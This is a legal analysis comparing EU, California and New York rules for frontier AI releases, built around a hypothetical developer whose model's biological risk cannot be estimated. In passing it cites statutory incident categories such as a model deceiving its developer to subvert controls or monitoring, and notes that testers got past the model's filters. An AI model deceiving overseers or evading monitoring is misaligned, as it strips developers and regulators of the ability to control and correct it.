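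Signatories may withdraw at any time. If Larkfield could not show acceptable risk under Measure 4.2, it could leave the Code and release Lark 4 to the public under Article 55 alone. The AI Office would almost certainly realise why Larkfield had left, and Larkfield would then have to explain why its remaining measures were adequate.

### The drafters' own reservations

The experts who chaired the drafting called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but in a statement published with the final text they also said that they had made difficult trade-offs, worked under legal constraints, and saw the Code as only one part of a wider system of regulation. They recommended regular updates, for instance every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. The European Commission has since promised a review at least every two years.

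The chairs had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only about five to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They also worried about the AI Office's capacity. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and found that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. This matters for Lark 4 because the AI Office needs experts to tell a sound justification from a weak one.

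The Code's objectives state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*). The vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces these objectives on an unofficial website.

### Criticism and replies

ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about Measure 4.2, since Article 55 contains no comparable condition for release. The Code is voluntary and companies may comply in other ways, but that option matters less in practice if the AI Office uses the Code as its benchmark for everyone. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration went further and accused the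 Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Other critics find the Code too lenient. Papadatos, who contributed feedback during the drafting, objects in AI Frontiers that companies decide which risks are acceptable. He contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. But he concedes that regulators would find it hard to set such limits for every AI risk while AI risk management is so immature. With a fixed limit, Larkfield could not choose a convenient rule for Lark 4, but the number of attackers would still be unknown.

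Papadatos also criticises the Code for leaving out models that companies use only internally, because the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market. This is a real gap for a model that never reaches the market, but a narrower one for a model like Lark 4, because Measure 4.2 also covers development and use, and the Code defines use to include the signatory's own use.

CSET criticises the Code for requiring little public disclosure. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Larkfield has a good reason to keep secret how testers got past Lark 4's filters, but that reason does not apply to its acceptance criteria, which outsiders could assess without learning how to attack the model.

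In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including evaluation results. Verification could reveal that Larkfield had left out successful attacks on its filters or overstated the strength of its tests. It could also establish whether Larkfield's uncertainty is as large as its evidence implies, though it could not supply the missing estimate of how much Lark 4 would help an attacker.

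## What do California and New York require?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report their findings on each new model, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. Larkfield may therefore release Lark 4 in both states despite the evidence gap, as long as its own framework permits the release and it describes the gap honestly.

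### Who must comply in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. Its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an older model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The $500 million threshold for *large* frontier developers applies to the combined gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

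Larkfield is a large frontier developer. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a model identical to Lark 4 would have fewer duties. It would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use it against the start-up even if the start-up lied. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for further legislation.

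### The safety framework

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These five matter most for an evidence gap:

- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies in response to its assessments;
- how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
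- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight.

The other five are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and internal governance.

Larkfield must therefore describe how it decides whether to release a model, but SB 53 lets it choose the test. It could require every defensible estimate of the risk to be below one catastrophe in 100,000 years, or require only that its filters stop eight in ten attackers.

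The word "adequacy" might support a slightly stricter reading. A company can hardly review whether its mitigations are adequate without some idea of what they have to achieve, so a framework with no criterion arguably fails to describe the review. The Act also defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that provided for no mitigation would not qualify. But even on this reading, Larkfield could choose a lenient criterion.

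The California legislature's findings say the Act is meant to increase transparency, and add that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. No section of the Act makes such care a condition for release. New York's original statute did contain such a condition, but the 2026 amendment deleted it.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces earlier drafts of California's law, which would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether Larkfield followed its framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough. The enacted law requires neither the detailed description nor the audit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar Illinois law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does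 require independent audits.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Larkfield could apparently loosen its criterion, release Lark 4 under the looser criterion the same day, and publish the justification four weeks later.

### The transparency report

Larkfield must publish a transparency report before it deploys Lark 4 or at the same time. Every frontier developer has to include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with its own website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarise:

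- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Larkfield can therefore give Lark 4 to outside testers without a report, but it needs one before letting vetted laboratories use the model for their own research.

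California's report only has to summarise what the developer assessed and found, whereas the European Model Report must justify why the risks are acceptable. SB 53 also lets developers choose their tests in their own frameworks, so a company that plans few tests will have few results to publish. This gives developers a reason to test less, although a company that has tested little has little basis for claiming its model is safe.

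Larkfield may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It could reasonably remove the techniques testers used to get past Lark 4's filters, but it would struggle to justify removing the fact that they succeeded, because that is of little use to an attacker.

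### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential. The office would learn little from them about Lark 4's main danger, which comes from what outsiders might do with it.

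All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
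- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, an event counts as an incident only if it causes actual harm, except in cases of deception by a model. Suppose a user gets past Lark 4's filters and obtains detailed help with a pathogen, but police arrest him before he can make anything. Larkfield would learn something about how many people attempt such attacks and how much the model helps them, which are the two things it cannot estimate. SB 53 would not require Larkfield to report the case, though the EU Code of Practice could require it to update its Model Report. If someone stole Lark 4's weights, Larkfield's control argument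 would fail immediately, but California would not require a report until someone was hurt.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and may not punish them for it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly, and normally inform officers and directors every quarter.

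An engineer at Larkfield who knows only that Lark 4's risk is unknown may not have reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger. But if Larkfield publicly called the risk negligible, she could report a suspected violation of the ban on misleading statements. She would need evidence of what the company knew, which is much easier to find than evidence that the model is dangerous.

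### The ban on false and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. The wording appears to cover interviews and blog posts, because it is not limited to the documents the Act requires.

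The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not protect a public claim by Larkfield's chief executive that Lark 4 is harmless, even a sincere one, if the company's own tests gave no reasonable basis for it.

The exception protects honest mistakes. Suppose Larkfield wrote in early 2026, based on competent tests, that Lark 3 could not help with biological weapons, and better tests later cast doubt on this. The statement was reasonable when Larkfield made it, but repeating it after the new results would not be.

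The Attorney General enforces the ban through civil actions and would normally have to prove the violation. If Larkfield announced that Lark 4 posed no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could not prove the claim false, because nobody can show that the model is dangerous. But the claim would still be misleading if it implied evidence that Larkfield did not have. To prove that, the Attorney General would need Larkfield's test results and internal estimates but would not have to establish the true risk.

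SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies. If they did so here, Larkfield would have to show that its reassuring claim was reasonable, and the evidence gap would count against it.

### What may a developer in an evidence gap say?

Larkfield could describe the evidence truthfully and fairly by writing that Lark 4 passes biology tests that the company's earlier models failed, that testers sometimes get past the safeguards, that nobody has shown that the resulting answers would enable an attack, and that the company cannot rule out a catastrophic risk.

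Larkfield could mislead its readers by publishing only some of its findings. The statement "We found no proof that Lark 4 would enable an attack" is true, but it sounds reassuring unless the company adds that its tests could not have settled the question. Publishing a single estimate could also mislead readers. The midpoint of Larkfield's range on a logarithmic scale is √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹), or about one catastrophe in 3,000 years. Publishing that figure without the full range, from one in a million to one in ten, would imply that Larkfield knows far more than it does.

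"We cannot rule it out" can also mislead by understating a risk. If a controlled trial had shown that Lark 4 makes novices much better at the relevant laboratory work, the sentence would still be true, but it would omit the most important result. It is a fair summary only while the evidence is inconclusive. It would also become less informative if Larkfield used it for every model, including those that fail all the biology tests.

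If the evidence gap is real, the sentence complies with the ban on misleading statements as long as the rest of the report is equally candid. Larkfield must still summarise its assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and it must still follow its framework. If the framework allows only models whose highest estimate is below one in 100,000, Larkfield comes close to admitting a violation by including the sentence.

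SB 53 otherwise attaches no consequence to the admission. Larkfield can write that the risk may be as high as one catastrophe in ten years and release Lark 4 on the same day, although a plaintiff might later quote that sentence in court.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing or deficient documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a bigger company.

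### What differs in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its transparency report requirement and its ban on misleading statements, including the good-faith exception, are almost identical to California's. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some other provisions "a marked departure". The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

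| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
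| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule to which the office agrees |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs |
| Territorial reach | No specific clause | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York |
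| Penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | No provision |
| Power to make rules | Office may recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reports | Office may do the same, implement the Act through rules, and consider further reporting duties |

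The words "in detail" in New York's law could matter in practice. A framework that only promised that senior managers would consider whether safeguards are adequate might pass in California, but it would be hard to defend in New York. Larkfield could satisfy both states with one detailed document, and the rule it describes could still be lenient, because New York requires more detail but not a stricter standard.

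Larkfield wants to deploy Lark 4 in New York, so the territorial clause covers the company wherever it has its headquarters. Larkfield could avoid the Act only by keeping the model's development, deployment and operation entirely out of the state.

### Registration and the new office

Registration is the only condition in either law that a developer must meet to deploy a model at all. The codified section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The section lists no information about the model's risk, and it gives the office no express power to refuse a filing because a model may be dangerous.

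The daily penalty for failing to register adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any large developer. The Paypers reports that the state may also take other action against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson gave no details. Whether a court could order an unregistered developer to stop is a separate question.

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul proposed it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that she announced the hire only in September and said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict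 Guidelines* names the hire as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, and reports that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law.

The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks. Its experts could judge whether Larkfield's tests were any good, which a small staff might struggle to do alone.

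The department's power to make rules under the Act is broader than its power to enforce it, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as broad. The office itself can penalise only missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid contributions. Penalties for a misleading report, a late incident report or a breach of a framework require a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

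The office may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication duties, such as a duty to send frameworks directly to the office. It could probably use this power to make Larkfield disclose the full range of its estimates, but it could hardly set a maximum level of risk, because the Act contains no such limit to implement.

DIGIT appears to have issued no regulations by December 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide that covers events up to mid-November, cites only guidance from the department. In that guidance, the department asks for the summaries on internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due on 30 April. According to Infobae, the office also says on its website that a 24-hour warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report.

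### Releasing Lark 4 in both states

Suppose Larkfield wants to release Lark 4 to the public in California and New York on 1 February 2027, with its current filters. It must first register in New York and publish its framework. It must also publish the transparency report by the day of release, but it does not need anyone's approval.

Larkfield's EU framework rules out this release. Once Larkfield publishes that framework as its American framework, California and New York both require it to comply. Neither state requires Larkfield to use the European rule, so it could try to write a looser one for American releases. That would be awkward to justify in public, because a pandemic that started with an American user could easily reach Europe.

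Now suppose Larkfield adopts the looser rule, calls the risk "negligible" in its transparency report and releases the model. At 9 a.m. on 1 May, Larkfield has good reason to believe from its logs that someone used Lark 4's expert-level help in a biological attack that injured 60 people. It must report this to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 May, even if it is still investigating. It must report to California by 16 May, if having good reason to believe this counts as discovering it. If the attacker is still at large and may strike again, Larkfield must also alert an appropriate authority in each state within 24 hours.

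If Larkfield missed both states' reporting deadlines, it would have committed two violations in each state, counting the misleading report. The maximum penalties would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. Neither Act gives the 60 injured people a right to sue over these violations, so they would have to seek compensation under other law.

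## Why do the state laws contain no ban on unreasonably risky models?

Lawmakers in both states passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but neither ban survived. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban by amendment. The bans might not have kept Lark 4 off the market anyway, because the state would have had to prove that the model's risk was unreasonable.

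### What the two bans said

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computation, along with some fine-tuned versions. It barred developers from releasing such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban also applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

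The bill added duties of reasonable care. Before release, for example, a developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. To judge whether it had done so, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. The Attorney General could have sought damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). Violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety would also have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations.

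The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained a shorter ban, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

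An earlier draft from the New York State Senate contained the same ban, along with annual audits and protection for employees who raised concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the audits and the employee protection to the original law, but lawmakers had dropped both before the bill passed in June 2025.

The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Hochul had signed the original Act into law on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after that, 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so New York's ban was in force for about a week unless another measure postponed its start.

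### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment. He did not mention the "unreasonable risk" standard.

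The scope of SB 1047 doesn't fully explain why California has no ban. A year after vetoing that bill, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on the largest companies.

Newsom's demand for evidence is more relevant to Lark 4. He wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. It is hard to meet both conditions when evidence is lacking. If California acts only on demonstrated risks, it has no reason to stop Lark 4, and an attack might be the first clear demonstration of the risk.

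The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later warned in an analysis that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's main sponsor, responded to the veto by saying that developers of a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to regulate how companies develop models because it cannot enforce limits on how people use them. This argument is convincing for Lark 4, since someone planning a biological attack will not obey a rule on permitted uses.

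Newsom also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, published in June 2025. It called for transparency and whistleblower protection, according to Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The legislature cited the report in SB 53 and included both measures. These recommendations are a good argument for a disclosure law but not against a ban, because a state can require disclosure and also prohibit the most dangerous releases, as the original RAISE Act did.

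### The negotiation in New York

New York's governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers later amend it (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025). Her proposal removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and the requirement for safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm, a person familiar with the talks told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

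Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new oversight office, but not the ban. Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This criticism fits the ban, but she was criticizing the whole bill. Another argument for her version was consistency between the states. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the patchwork of state rules.

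The sponsors still claimed a victory. Assembly Member Alex Bores told City & State that the deal had proved SB 53, California's law, "is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law does go further on incident reports and oversight, but it restricts the release of dangerous models no more than California's does.

### Was "unreasonable" too vague?

Industry groups had asked Hochul to veto the bill. NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) objected to liability for "vague, unpredictable, and undefined misuses" and listed "unreasonable risk" among the unclear terms. The AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* also objected to vague standards, arguing that they would burden open-source developers.

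Neither bill defined "unreasonable". Larkfield could not have learned from either text whether a risk of one catastrophe in 1,000 years was acceptable, so the complaint has some merit. But the enacted laws also rely on reasonableness, in the good-faith exception to their ban on misleading statements. That test is easier to apply, because a court can compare a statement with what the company knew when it made it. A court applying the ban on unreasonably risky models would have had to judge a risk that nobody can measure.

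One remedy is to let an agency define the standard over time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed this for a federal law, with standards that could draw on industry best practices. The group also defended the RAISE Act's ban, arguing that it "would provide recourse" against companies that fail to protect the public.

The industry's other main complaint was that developers would have to answer for other people's crimes. NetChoice pointed out that nobody holds a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds, and the trade association CCIA (2025) objected to liability for uses that developers cannot control. Both overlooked how narrow the final text was. Harm by an attacker counted only if all of these conditions were met:

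- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The earlier draft had required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Lawmakers had therefore conceded part of what the industry wanted before the bill passed.

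The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban under "strict liability". The label is partly right, because a careful developer would still have violated the ban if the remaining risk was unreasonable. But the developer's precautions would have made it harder to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and the Act gave victims no right to sue over a violation.

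### Would the bans have stopped Lark 4?

New York's original ban applied no matter who found the unreasonable risk. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it more narrowly, as applying when a company's own tests find such a risk. If the ban were in force and the Attorney General sued to stop Larkfield from releasing Lark 4 to the public with its current filters, Larkfield's tests would still be the main evidence, and they are inconclusive.

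Neither bill shifted the burden of proof to the developer, so the Attorney General would normally have to prove that the risk is more likely than not unreasonable. If the court treated any risk above one catastrophe in 100,000 years as unreasonable, she would lose a case over Lark 4, because defensible estimates of its risk fall both above and below that limit.

She could argue instead that it is unreasonable to take such a gamble with other people's lives, whatever the true figure turns out to be. To estimate the risk, she could treat every order of magnitude in Larkfield's ranges as equally likely. There would then be an average of about 21 serious attackers a year, and each one who got past the filters would add, on average, about a one in 700 chance of catastrophe. If one in ten got past, the expected number of catastrophes would be 21 × 1/10 × 1/700 = 0.003 a year, about 300 times the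 limit.

Larkfield would reply that the evidence doesn't support treating these values as equally likely, and that the average comes almost entirely from the top of each range. Neither bill specified how courts should treat this kind of uncertainty, so the outcome is hard to predict. Missing evidence alone would not have been a violation, but a court might have counted it against a developer that released a potentially catastrophic model with weak safeguards.

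The duties of care would have been easier to enforce. Suppose Larkfield's competitors already use filters that only one attacker in 1,000 gets past. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have argued that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care by using much weaker filters, and sought an injunction requiring better ones. She would not have had to establish Lark 4's true risk. But once Larkfield installed the better filters, it could have released Lark 4 even though the model's risk might still be as high as one catastrophe in 1,000 years.

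SB 1047 would also have helped the state gather evidence. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer of Larkfield would have had to sign a statement assessing the nature and magnitude of the critical harms Lark 4 might reasonably cause, and the risk that the company's protocol was insufficient.

### A rule that requires proof before release

A stricter law could forbid release until the developer proves that the risk is acceptable. The table compares such a rule with a ban under which the state must prove that the risk is unreasonable. Both use the limit of one catastrophe in 100,000 years. In the last row, new evidence has established that there are at least ten serious attackers a year and that Lark 4 adds at least one in 1,000 to the chance of catastrophe for each attacker who gets past the current filters.

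| Release of Lark 4 | Defensible estimates per year | State must prove unreasonable risk | Developer must prove acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, current filters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Public, better filters | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Vetted laboratories, better filters | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 million | Allowed | Allowed |
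| Public, current filters, new evidence of danger | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two rules lead to different results only when the evidence can't settle whether a model's risk is acceptable. The bans that were dropped would have been useful against a developer that knew its model was dangerous and released it anyway. The enacted laws forbid such a release only if the developer's own framework does.

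The stricter rule would have closed the gap, but it would also have kept Lark 4 from the public even if the model was harmless, and further tests of the filters would have done little to change that. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code of Practice is less strict because the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), in which trade associations opposed the Act, objected that its supporters had not demonstrated that the new rules would meaningfully advance AI safety. This places a burden of proof on legislators, who will find it hard to show how much a ban would help if nobody can show how dangerous the models are.

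### Could a ban return?

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act requires the new oversight office to publish an annual report, starting in 2028, with any updates to the law that it recommends. The office could recommend a ban on unreasonably risky models, but the legislature would have to pass it.

In Congress, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* uses much of SB 53's vocabulary but defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. Under this definition, a theft of Lark 4's weights would be an incident immediately. The definition does not determine whether Larkfield may release the model.

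Cooley reported in 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Such a federal law could affect both SB 53 and the RAISE Act and, depending on its wording, might also prevent states from restoring a ban.

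## Can a developer break the law by departing from its own safety framework?

Yes, a developer can break the law this way in California now, and in New York from January 2027. California's SB 53 sets no limit on risk, but a large developer that writes a limit into its published framework must follow that limit, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The duty is only as strict as the framework, which the developer can write vaguely or change.

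### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose Larkfield's framework allows a public release only if every defensible estimate of the risk is at most one catastrophe in 100,000 years. Even with better filters, the estimates for Lark 4 go up to one in 1,000 years. If Larkfield releases the model anyway, the evidence gap counts against it, because the state only has to show that Larkfield's own range of estimates extends above the limit, not that Lark 4 is dangerous.

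A slightly different promise would reverse this result. The table compares three rules that Larkfield might write.

| Rule in the framework | Public release of Lark 4 | What the state must prove to show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if every defensible estimate is at most 1 in 100,000 a year | Forbidden | At least one defensible estimate is higher |
| No release if the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year | Allowed in practice | The risk really is higher |
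| No release if Larkfield concludes that the risk is unacceptable | Allowed | Larkfield had reached that conclusion |

The second rule uses the same number as the first, but the state could not enforce it while the evidence was inconclusive. Under the third rule, the state would need evidence such as internal emails to show what Larkfield's managers had concluded. Larkfield could avoid a breach by never reaching a conclusion.

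### Vague rules and amendments

A developer can also leave out the number and promise to keep risks "acceptable" or safeguards "appropriate". The state would then have to persuade a court that the developer broke a rule with several plausible meanings. The California Legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but that instruction applies to the Act, not to the documents developers write.

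A developer can amend a strict rule that becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish the change within 30 days but not to give advance notice, and nobody has to accept its justification.

SB 53 does not specify which version binds the developer during those 30 days. The grace period suggests that the new version applies immediately. But the Act also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the state could argue that the old version applies until the developer publishes the new one. If Larkfield left its strict rule online for four weeks while following a looser one, it would also risk violating the ban on misleading statements about its compliance. Publishing the change before the release would be much safer.

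Anthropic supported SB 53 and published a compliance framework for it in December 2025. The company argued that under the law, commitments in these frameworks "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). This fairly describes the rule on amendments, which lets companies abandon their commitments if they do so openly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

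The older of OpenAI's two relevant documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, but the framework's introduction adds that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risks during development.

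The promise about High models requires OpenAI to judge the risk sufficiently low before it deploys them, but the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticised the sections on safeguards for not stating a level of assurance and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The newer document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI presents it as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. OpenAI may deploy a model if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, allowing for safety margins, but will not deploy it without further safeguards if the risk exceeds them. The framework has no express rule for cases where it is unclear whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement to document why the risks are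 acceptable suggests that OpenAI is not permitted to deploy in those cases, but the framework does not define "acceptable" with a number.

The framework is clearer about uncertainty when it describes capabilities. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is an example of past practice, not a promise to do the same with every model.

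The newer framework also describes a top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it has no rule to halt development. The newer framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases. OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The promise to halt therefore appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI does not present as its legal framework.

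The state could argue that the older document binds OpenAI too. That document contains written protocols for managing severe risks, which is roughly how SB 53 defines a framework, and OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices. OpenAI could reply that it has designated the newer document as its SB 53 framework, and that "severe harm" in the older one means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the figures in SB 53. The Act does not settle whether a developer with two such documents can choose which one binds it.

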